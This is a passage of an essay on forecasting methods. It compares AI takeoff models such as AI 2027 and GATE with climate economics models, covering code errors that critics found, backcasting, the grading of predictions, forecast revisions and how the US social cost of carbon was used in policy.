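The criticism applies more to the headlines than to the models. Lifland's August range for the Automated Coder extended to 2070, and in most runs with his original settings, research taste alone did not produce an explosion. In the clearest miss so far, Anthropic's progress was faster than expected, reaching a pace that had a probability of less than 4 percent in Kokotajlo's model. One miss doesn't show that takeoff models give stalls enough weight, but it counts against assuming that they always overestimate speed.

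Forecasters sometimes leave the slowest outcomes out of their calculations. Davidson's 2023 median takeoff of 3.6 years includes only runs in which AI capable of all cognitive work arrives before 2100. Excluding the other runs is reasonable for estimating how long takeoff lasts once it happens, but readers who want to know what to expect need those runs too.

Pindyck defines a climate catastrophe as a fall in human welfare rather than as a temperature. Most takeoff models estimate only the speed of takeoff, which is like estimating warming without its effect on welfare. A four-month takeoff might cause a catastrophe or bring cures for diseases, and a ten-year takeoff might also go badly.

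### Catastrophic loss in GATE

Epoch AI's overview of GATE describes no term for catastrophe, although GATE is the takeoff model where one would expect it, because it has a welfare function. Welfare depends only on consumption, and neither of the optional additions includes a risk of disaster. The spillovers from AI research that the "myopic" planner undervalues are all positive. Slower AI development can therefore save money in this framework but can't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

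Adding a small risk of disaster would change that. If a takeoff puts all future welfare at risk and the planner discounts that welfare at 1 percent a year, postponing everything by a year reduces its value by about 1 percent. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the delay would have to lower that chance by about three points. The rate of time preference would then matter as much in GATE as it does in DICE.

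Such a term would also bring back the dismal theorem. In the kind of welfare function that GATE uses, utility at zero consumption is minus infinity if η is 1 or more. Any chance of extinction would then outweigh every benefit of AI. The modeller would have to choose a floor, as Weitzman did, and should show how the recommended pace changes with it. Leaving the term out avoids this choice by treating the probability of disaster as zero.

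### Reporting both tails, including "never"

Forecasters should include the runs in which a milestone never arrives when they calculate percentiles. For example, suppose an AI milestone arrives after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 years in seven runs and never arrives in three others. The median of the seven arrivals is 2 years, but the median of all ten runs is 3.5 years and the 90th percentile is "never". If the milestone never arrives in more than half of the runs, there is no median date, and the forecaster should say so rather than report the median of only the runs in which it arrives.

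"Never" also needs a definition, because a simulation that stops in 2100 can only show that something did not happen by then. The cause matters too. A chip shortage might delay a milestone by ten years, an r below 1 might prevent an explosion altogether on fixed hardware, and a government might stop the work. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their slow tail leaves out political delay. Readers who want an unconditional forecast have to add it.

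Forecasters should report the speed of progress as well as the date. Genewein and colleagues warn that errors grow so quickly under explosive growth that a mean or median may be of little use to decision-makers. Probabilities of passing a few thresholds are more useful. Davidson and Houlden already publish some of these for fast progress, and the table extends them to slow progress. The table starts when AI can do all AI research and assumes a fixed number of chips.

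| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Ten or more years' worth of progress within one year | 18% |
| Three to ten years' worth | 39% |
| Less than three years' worth | 43% |
| Current methods stop working soon after full automation | Not modelled |
| AI discovers a radically better method | Not modelled |
| AI never becomes able to do all AI research | Excluded by assumption |

The third row groups two years of progress in one year, which would still be remarkable, with almost no progress. A forecaster with access to the runs should split it. The last three rows need rough probabilities based on judgment, like those Pindyck recommends for climate catastrophes. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they understate both tails by leaving out the fourth and fifth rows. Even a guess of 5 or 10 percent, labelled as a guess, would be more informative than a blank, because readers tend to take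 a blank for zero.

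## Checking a model against its code, the past and events

A forecaster can choose inputs and equations carefully, report both tails, and still publish a wrong number because of a bad row of data or a coding error. Once the model is public, other people can look for such mistakes, run the model backwards over past years (a backcast), and compare its predictions with events as they happen.

### One country's data

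In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used past weather and economic output in more than 1,600 regions to estimate how warming affects growth. They concluded that world income around the middle of the century would be 19 percent lower than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11 to 29 percent. They put the loss at $38 trillion a year, a figure that newspapers reported widely.

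Sixteen months later, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang published a comment in the same journal. The original paper's estimate for 2100, a loss of 62 percent, was about three times as large as earlier estimates, and they traced the difference to anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Without that country, the estimate agreed closely with earlier work (Retraction Watch, 2025). One country can matter this much because a standard regression minimises squared errors, so a region that misses the fitted line by 30 percentage points counts as much as 900 regions that miss it by one.

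Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK, raised the separate problem that regions in the same economy have good and bad years together, so 1,600 regions do not supply 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. The formula for correlated forecasting methods, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), gives a rough estimate of the loss. If every pair of regions had a correlation of only 0.01, an average over all 1,600 would be about as informative as an average over 94 independent regions.

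Kotz and colleagues accepted most of this. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) describes how they corrected the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999, added controls for similar anomalies, and allowed for correlation between regions. The central estimate of the loss fell from 19 to 17 percent, and the dollar figure from $38 trillion to $32 trillion. Estimated damage fell from six to five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. The likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. They agreed that the changes were too large for a correction and retracted their original paper in December 2025. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the new version still ignored strong correlations between distant regions with similar economies.

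Removing Uzbekistan cut the estimate for 2100 by about two thirds, while correcting its data and adding controls cut the mid-century estimate by a tenth. The comparison isn't exact, because the years differ, but an estimate that depends so much on how someone treats five years of data from one country is weaker than its new range suggests. Rerunning the regression with each country left out in turn could have revealed the problem before publication. Peer reviewers either did not ask for this test or did not notice its result.

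By then the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had built the estimates into its climate scenarios. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* defends the broad finding by noting that the institute's own projections, from different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude. That is better support than a second run on the repaired data. But 6 percent and 31 percent are also of roughly the same order of magnitude, and the difference would matter to a bank deciding how much capital to set aside. The institute also mentions a later criticism, that the original paper added up the delayed effects of each hot year without letting them fade. Checking the data would not reveal such a mistake, because it is in the choice of equation.

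### A curve that never entered the simulation

Takeoff models use much less data than climate integrated assessment models, so reading their code is a more useful check. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* had only about 300 lines of code. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do everything a leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. This milestone is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder (AC).

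The forecasters had two methods. One extended the trend in time horizons. The other, which they preferred, began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and added guesses about how long AI would take to get from doing well on those tasks to doing the real job. In the write-up, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and worked out when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of what the best human could score.

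titotal looked for this curve in the code and did not find it. The simulation took its dates from ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand.

| Source | 80 percent range for reaching a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Curve in the write-up | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Nikola Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Eli Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |

The curve's upper limit was a guess of 2.0, and the forecasters reported that changing it made little difference. But they had only tried limits from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target score of 1.5, so AI always reached the target. With a limit of 1.4, it never would. When titotal let the data choose the limit, the scores already seemed close to their maximum. titotal did not believe that result either, since early scores give as little information about the limit here as they do for time horizons.

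The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the forecasters had adjusted the curve by judgment and that readers could tell. The write-up gave the two forecasters' differing ranges and explained that they had adjusted the curve because the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record on RE-Bench. The project agreed that the explanation was unclear and rewrote it. But a quarter without a record is a reason to expect the score of 1.5 later than the curve implied, and Jurkovic's range starts and ends earlier. He may have had another reason, but the stated one does not support his range.

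titotal also made a mistake. The first version of the critique accused the forecasters of leaving this input out of the write-up, when in fact it was in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal added a note withdrawing the accusation and apologising for the word "falsehood", but maintained that the text gave the impression that the curve fed into the simulation. Both sides' corrections are easy to find because the critique, the code and the reply are all public.

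Reading the code also revealed smaller inconsistencies. One of the guessed steps assumed that time horizons would be doubling every three months when AI reached it. In a superexponential run, the doubling time would have fallen to three months about eight doublings earlier, and would be about 1.3 months by that step. The simulation also appeared to start from the day it was run, so the same settings could give a different answer a week later.

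### The graph that people shared

The *AI 2027* website showed METR's measurements with a rising curve through them. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, described a version of this graph as the scenario's prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo posted that new data seemed consistent with it, but that it was far too early to tell. titotal noticed that the curve did not match any version of the model, and Lifland confirmed that it only gave a rough sense of the forecast. The original graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AI systems. Its caption gave 15 percent as the amount by which each doubling became easier, but the model used 10 percent.

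The forecasters later found a worse error themselves. They had meant each doubling of the time horizon to take 15 percent less time than the last, but the code applied this reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. Starting from 2, repeatedly doubling the horizon gives 4, 8, 16 and 32, while repeatedly doubling its logarithm gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

The AI Futures Project apologised for the bug but thinks titotal exaggerated its importance. The faulty curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so measurements that landed near it would have looked even better against the real forecast. But the bug still matters to a reader who wants to know how the forecast is doing, because the answer depends on which curve the reader has seen. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that time horizons had grown at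 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, and at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the graph, which makes the forecast almost exactly on track by the first comparison and about 50 percent too fast by the second.

### Running the equations backwards

The model assumed that AI would speed up research more and more on the way to a superhuman coder. If m₀ is the speed-up today, m₁ the speed-up at the superhuman coder, and x the fraction of the distance covered so far, the code used

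V = m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^x

and then averaged V with 1, because AI did not speed up the growth of computing power. Nothing in the equation ties it to the future. Someone who makes x negative gets the speed of progress in earlier years.

titotal did this with Jurkovic's settings. The result for 2022 was about 0.6, meaning that research then moved at 60 percent of the baseline rate, and that progress by 2025 was roughly two thirds faster than it had been three years before. In the same write-up, Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools of the 2022–2024 period made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster. A speed-up below 1 doesn't even make sense if 1 stands for research without AI. To get both the past and the present right with this equation, titotal calculated, the speed-up at the superhuman coder would have to be 1.17, so that automating all coding would hardly matter.

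Lifland had intended something different. He wanted the *extra* speed to grow by a constant factor:

V = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1)]^x

The table compares the two with his median values, 1.1 for today's speed-up and 8.5 for the speed-up at the superhuman coder.

| Point on the path (x) | As coded | As intended |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, in the past | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0, today | 1.10 | 1.10 |
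| 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 0.75 | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 1, superhuman coder | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two versions agree today and at the end of the path, which are the points a modeller is most likely to check. In between, the coded version is up to about 60 percent too fast, but nobody can check those values because they lie in the future. The error is obvious only in the values for the past. Correcting it made the median date nine months later.

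The AI Futures Project then repeated the backcast. Before looking at the result, the forecasters collected six people's estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research, and the corrected equation gave results within the uncertainty of those estimates. In the backcast of time horizons, the superexponential version now fitted the past much better, which the forecasters attributed largely to luck because they had not tried the backcast before publishing. The exponential version now fitted the data from 2024 onwards better and the three earliest points worse.

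There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on backcasts. METR's trend combines three sets of tasks, and the oldest systems' time horizons, which are only a few seconds long, may not mean much. The research speed-up has no measured record, so agreement with six people's estimates shows only that the model fits its makers' beliefs about the past, which may be wrong. A failed backcast is more informative than a successful one, because if the equations contradict what the modeller believes about 2022, at least one of the two has to change.

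Climate modellers can test the physical half of an IAM against more than a century of recorded temperatures, but they have no similar record for testing its damage function at high temperatures.

Fixing the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, pointed out, along with a few the forecasters found themselves, moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The forecasters paid each critic $500 from a bounty they had offered for criticism. Kokotajlo calls such errors normal, and mentions an OpenAI forecaster who estimated that running transformative AI would take 100 million to 10 billion times as much computing power as running GPT-4, which Kokotajlo thought was far off. He is probably right, so forecasters should expect such errors. A range that covers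 only uncertainty about the inputs is too narrow for a model that no outsider has checked.

### Solar power and the limits of a model's imagination

The clearest failure of IAMs against events was in projecting the price of solar power. Process-based models use projections of each technology's cost to find the cheapest energy system. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from such models of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and all were below 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

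| | Fall per year | Cost after ten years, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Above every projection | 6% | 54 |
| What happened | 15% | 20 |

The nearly three thousand projections were all too pessimistic about the cost of solar because the models shared assumptions, including limits on how fast solar could grow and "floor" costs below which it could not fall. The actual cost fell below one floor after another. The large collection of scenarios therefore gave a false idea of the uncertainty, much as a Monte Carlo simulation does when every run contains the same mistake. The error also made cutting emissions look more expensive than it was.

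Way and colleagues prefer to extrapolate each technology's past record, using methods that they and others had backtested on more than 50 technologies. One method assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Takeoff forecasters can't copy this approach entirely because they have no comparable set of earlier takeoffs, but they can test how well their methods would have predicted benchmark scores, revenue or time horizons a year or two ahead.

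### Wrong inputs and wrong equations

When a forecast is wrong, the modeller needs to know which part failed. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 old projections of global temperature with observations, and ten agreed. The number rose to 14 when they corrected for differences between the emissions and other influences that modellers had assumed and those that occurred. Four of the seven failures therefore came from wrong assumptions about those influences, while the physics was sound.

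Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model may also have had sound equations and poor inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, its median date for transformative AI was around 2040, and correcting some key inputs that were badly off moves it to around 2030. Unlike the temperature comparison, this correction can't yet be checked against a known outcome. It only replaces one forecast with another, and the people who consider the new inputs better already expected an early date. The case does show that changes to the inputs alone can move the answer by ten years within about three years of publication.

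### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to check against events than most forecasts because it made dozens of specific predictions about 2025 and 2026. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year. For each measure, they estimated the actual pace of progress as a fraction of the pace in the scenario, and their overall estimate was about 65 percent.

Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72 to 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the middle of 2025. The best score was 74.5 percent, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted. The estimated speed-up of research from AI was behind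 schedule mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gave 58 to 66 percent. Treating each prediction separately, which the forecasters consider a worse method, gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. In July they added a note that further data put the pace at about 75 percent, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

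Those later figures don't quite measure the same thing as the first, because in August the forecasters removed some old predictions from the grading. Among them were the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would include the miss on SWE-bench. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but the misses have to be counted when judging how good the forecast was.

The differences matter because the forecasters use the grade to predict dates. For example, the scenario was published in April 2025, and its takeoff year starts 21 months later, in January 2027. To predict when takeoff will actually start, the forecasters divide those 21 months by the pace and count from April 2025.

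| Pace | Where it comes from | Scenario's January 2027 arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average, February | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline, February | December 2027 |
| 75% | Note of July | August 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | March 2027 |

This method assumes that the scenario gets the order and relative timing of events right and only the speed wrong. None of the predictions graded so far test that assumption for the takeoff itself. Most of what *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 would also appear in a scenario where AI improves steadily for twenty years, so a good grade is much better evidence about the near future than about a takeoff.

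The forecasters graded the descriptive predictions more loosely. The scenario had coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted this as right in spirit, although they did not think people used agents much in Slack. They were stricter about the prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, writing that they would probably have heard if that had happened. They also doubted that the leading companies had reached the level of security in the scenario. A grader with no stake in the result would be more convincing, particularly for predictions that can be counted as right in spirit.

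### Who else was wrong, and in which direction

A forecast at 65 or 75 percent of the right pace looks better when compared with other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but also underestimated the pace. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18.

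| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
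| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd includes the failures of his own forecasts, which were more aggressive than most. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, as it did, so he set his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one.

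He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on the forecasters' own grade of 70 to 90 percent. His ranking compares them with other people but does not confirm that grade. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and he adds one independent figure, that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The verdict also depends on the period. In a survey about 2025 alone, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent, so they overestimated that year's progress on the test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* warns that these scores are limited evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. People who expected it before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what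 matters can expect rapid gains on them and still expect human-level AI late. Even if every benchmark forecast proved too low, that would not refute this person's long timeline.

### Learning, or following the news

The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their dates many times. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of the changes, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, partly because newspapers had misreported them. Several had compared the year the forecasters once thought most likely, 2027, with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Some had also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. These are the medians for artificial general intelligence, using the project's own conversions where a forecaster gave only a probability.

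| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 and no longer remembers why, though he thinks it was partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. He moved it to a later date in July 2025, after the corrections to the model and after METR found that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Kokotajlo changed his to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt.

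Some lengthening of timelines is automatic. If a forecaster gives an event the same chance every year, the median date moves one year later for each year that passes without the event. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in the nine months between April 2025 and January 2026, so this effect explains only part of the change.

The model's largest change, in December 2025, had little to do with recent events. With median inputs and superexponential growth, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

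| What changed | Delay |
|---|---|
| Estimates of inputs, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Slower assumed growth in chips and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments now need computing power | About 1 year |

The second row includes the interpolation error that titotal found and an assumption the forecasters had not realised they were making, that ideas do not get harder to find. The last row covers the repair of an omission. So at least half of the delay came from thinking harder about the equations, which teaches more about the old model than about AI. Only about 0.6 years came from a prediction that had visibly failed, because time horizons at 80 percent reliability had grown more slowly than expected. But the later February grading, against a slightly different run of the old model, found horizons growing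 a little faster than predicted.

When the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in April 2026, it was responding much more to new evidence. It switched to the new version of METR's test and added three new AI systems. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A shorter doubling time is a proper response to faster growth, although a few months of data can't show whether it will continue.

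Another of Kokotajlo's changes is harder to defend. He lowered the time horizon an AI would need to count as an AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at his new pace accounts for six months of a total change of about a year and a half. A shorter horizon may be enough if the new system was more useful than its measured horizon had led him to expect. But that measured horizon was already included in the trend, so he may have counted the same good impression twice. The threshold should be based on what the job requires, because data can't prove a forecast wrong if the forecaster adjusts the threshold after each release.

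*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, describes a test for revisions like these. The test squares each change in the probability of an event by a fixed date and adds up the squares until the answer is known. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the sum should on average equal p × (1 − p), where p is the first probability. If p is 55 percent, that is about 0.25. The corrections to the *AI 2027* model moved the probability from 55 to 30 percent, which adds 0.06 to the sum. If the probability then hypothetically went to 10 percent and back up to 60, the sum would already be 0.35 with the question still open. That could be bad luck on one question, but a forecaster whose probabilities moved this much on question after question would be overreacting.

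A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake of revising too little each time, which tends to produce long runs of revisions in the same direction. A forecaster who takes in all the evidence at once should not be able to guess the direction of the next revision from the last one. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier or stayed put from 2018 to 2024, then moved later at every recorded change until January 2026, and then moved earlier again. These long runs suggest that he revised too little, and they count against the simple charge that he overreacts to each headline. But only a dozen changes are recorded, and some of them were automatic, so neither fault is certain.

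In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people updated too quickly after METR's November report on Anthropic, and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He contrasts the report with a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. He converts this into a speed-up in research labour of about 1.3 times, whereas Anthropic's staff had reported 12 times. Tadepalli had endorsed the report's conclusions at first, but within weeks he moved back towards his earlier view.

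The best way to tell whether revisions improve a model's forecasts or only fit it to recent news is to keep the old versions. The forecasters could freeze each release and score all of them on the next quarter's time horizons, uplift and revenue. If the revisions were real improvements, newer versions would predict this unseen data better than older ones, rather than only fitting the previous quarter well. The August 2026 version did badly on its first test of this kind, the acceleration that METR reported in November. Nobody has published the same test for the versions of April 2025, December 2025 and April 2026, although the code for a fair comparison should still exist.

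## Using a forecast in policy

A forecast can influence policy long before anyone knows whether it is accurate. US regulators have used the social cost of carbon since 2008, so there is a long record of how a government uses such a number and what happened when critics attacked it. Forecasts of AI takeoff have a much shorter record, and their effects are harder to identify.

### A price that changed with each administration

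The Environmental Protection Agency began pricing carbon in its rules after a 2008 court ruling on fuel economy standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In 2010 a working group under President Obama replaced the agencies' separate estimates with a common one of $21 a tonne, the equally weighted average of results from the DICE, PAGE and FUND models at a 3 percent discount rate. The figure rose to $33 in 2013.

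President Trump disbanded the group in 2017. The EPA kept using similar models but counted only damage inside the United States and applied discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. In a 2019 rule on power plants, its estimates were $8 at the lower rate and $1 at the higher. The working group's figure had reached about $50 by then, so leaving out damage abroad cut the estimate roughly sixfold, and the 7 percent rate cut it another eightfold. President Biden restored the group in 2021. In 2023 the EPA published a new central estimate of $190, using newer models, worldwide damage and a rate of 2 percent.

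To see what these changes mean for a regulation, suppose a rule costs industry $300 million a year and prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions. It would break even at $30 a tonne. The table ignores inflation between the years.

| Estimate | Price per tonne | Value of the emissions prevented | Do benefits exceed costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | $210 million | No |
| 2013 | $33 | $330 million | Yes |
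| 2019 | $1–8 | $10–80 million | No |
| 2023 | $190 | $1.9 billion | Yes |
| 2025 | None | Nothing | No |

### From "too great" an uncertainty to zero

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. The order criticizes the calculation for "logical deficiencies" and "a poor basis in empirical science." In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to limit any analysis of greenhouse gases to the minimum that a statute plainly requires (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, memo M-25-27). He expected them to need a dollar figure in "few to none" of their decisions. He wrote that even agencies that count emissions because of a court ruling should not price them, because the uncertainties are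 "too great" and a price would mislead the public.

Several of Clark's eight uncertainties, such as the discount rate and the way climate affects the economy, are also on Pindyck's list. Clark also lists whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which Pindyck does not doubt. The cost of a climate rule can be uncertain too, although Clark contrasts uncertain climate damage with "more concrete costs and benefits". That cost depends on future growth and technology, which Clark himself says are hard to predict. Energy modellers, for example, were badly wrong about the price of solar power.

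A month later the EPA proposed to scrap carbon limits for new gas-fired and existing coal-fired power plants. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reports that the agency's analysis put no money value on the resulting climate damage and concentrated on the economic benefits of repeal. Harm with no money value adds nothing to a cost-benefit total, so the complaint that $190 was falsely precise had led, in practice, to a value of zero.

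Pindyck drew the opposite conclusion from the same doubts, arguing that they make emission cuts worth buying as insurance. Suppose an official thinks a tonne of carbon is equally likely to do $10 or $200 of damage. The expected damage is $105, and a cautious official would pay more than that to avoid the worse case. Using a value of zero makes sense only if the official is sure the damage is negligible, or thinks benefits from warming are likely enough to cancel it out.

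Critics like Pindyck probably did not cause the policy change. Trump had already reduced the price to almost nothing in 2019, without needing to argue that the damage was impossible to estimate. But the critique gave his administration a respectable reason to drop the number altogether, and as Clark used it, the critique did not require anyone to replace that number.

### The Heritage Foundation's runs and the reply

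The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the technical case for abandoning the social cost of carbon. In *Calculating the “Social Cost of Carbon” with the GIVE Model*, Frei, Dayaratna and Gae (2025) reran one of the models behind the EPA's 2023 estimate under different assumptions. The table shows their averages for a tonne emitted in 2030, at a 2 percent discount rate unless a different rate is listed.

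| Assumption | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| EPA settings | $219 |
| Discount rate of 1.5 percent | $350 |
| Discount rate of 2.5 percent | $145 |
| No damage counted after about 150 years | $127 |
| Climate sensitivity from Lewis (2022) | $195 |
| Climate sensitivity from Christy and McNider (2017) | $80 |
| Christy and McNider, with a discount rate of 2.5 percent | $52 |

Frei and colleagues conclude that a government can pick assumptions to justify rules it has already chosen, and they want Congress to ban the number. They also defend much higher discount rates, on the grounds that US shares have returned about 7 percent a year after inflation over two centuries.

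Resources for the Future, a research organisation that developed GIVE with the University of California, Berkeley, replied that these runs support a high price. Most reasonable changes leave the price between $100 and $200 a tonne for 2020 emissions, and it falls below $50 only with discount rates of 5 percent or more. The organisation argues that a ban would replace an uncertain range with "an overly precise estimate of exactly $0".

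The reply is right that Heritage's runs don't support zero. But "between $100 and $200" applies when one assumption changes at a time. When two change, as in the last row of the table, the price drops to a quarter of the EPA's. Heritage's best evidence for a value near zero comes from a different model, FUND. In a 2019 study, Dayaratna and two co-authors assumed larger gains for agriculture and got a price close to zero, with a substantial chance that extra emissions do more good than harm.

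One of Heritage's estimates also shows how poorly an average can describe such results. With the Lewis sensitivity, the average is $195 but the standard deviation is $4,782, because a few simulated futures are catastrophic. Even with 10,000 runs, the standard error of that average is about $48. The difference between $195 and the EPA's $219 could therefore be due to chance.

Heritage's charge of manipulation is harder to answer than its charge of uncertainty, because a wide and honest range does not stop a president from choosing the end he prefers. The social cost of carbon went from about $50 per ton to as little as $1 and then to $190 as administrations changed. The EPA's 2023 update went through public comment and outside review, which make such choices more visible, but its estimate still did not last.

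### Doing without the number

Some people who want strict climate policy also welcome the end of the social cost of carbon. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, an economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimates thinks Trump may have "the better argument" about the number, though not about climate policy. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy publishes the piece as the author's own view.

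The Biden administration defended its estimate by saying that it understates the damage because it omits effects like migration and conflict. The Columbia economist replies that the estimates of the included effects are unreliable too, because modellers extrapolate past relationships into a world where people will adapt in ways nobody can predict. Because the price changes with each reasonable assumption, politicians and judges can also use it to justify almost any decision. And if people notice the false precision, they may trust the sound parts of climate science less. Damage that can't be quantified may still be large.

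Other governments act without a damage estimate. The European Union justifies strict rules by the threat itself. Britain still gives emission cuts a value, but since 2009 it has based that value on its climate goals instead of on damage. However, Britain had passed a law with binding targets in 2008, and the Columbia economist acknowledges that the United States has no such law. Officials can do without a damage estimate when a legislature has set a target, but if agencies have no target and must compare costs with benefits, removing the estimate means that climate damage counts as zero.

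An agency in that position could still calculate the price per tonne at which a rule becomes worthwhile. For the invented rule above, that price is $30. An official who can't say whether the true figure is $50 or $350 can approve the rule because both exceed $30, and critics can dispute whether the true figure exceeds $30 instead of arguing over a central estimate.

### Who read the takeoff forecasts

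No agency has to enter an arrival date for AI in its accounts, so a takeoff forecast can't change a rule the way a carbon price can. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the forecast with the best evidence of having reached a senior official. Kokotajlo discussed it with Douthat on a *New York Times* podcast (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Vice President JD Vance, a later guest, told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

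The essay *se gyges response to ai 2027* quotes that remark as evidence that readers took the scenario for a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. In the interview, Vance treated a pause in AI development as conceivable but worried that China would not join it. A more favourable reading is that the scenario helped a vice president consider a pause at all. On either reading, Vance had read the forecast and talked about it, but the interview contains no example of a decision he made differently because of it.

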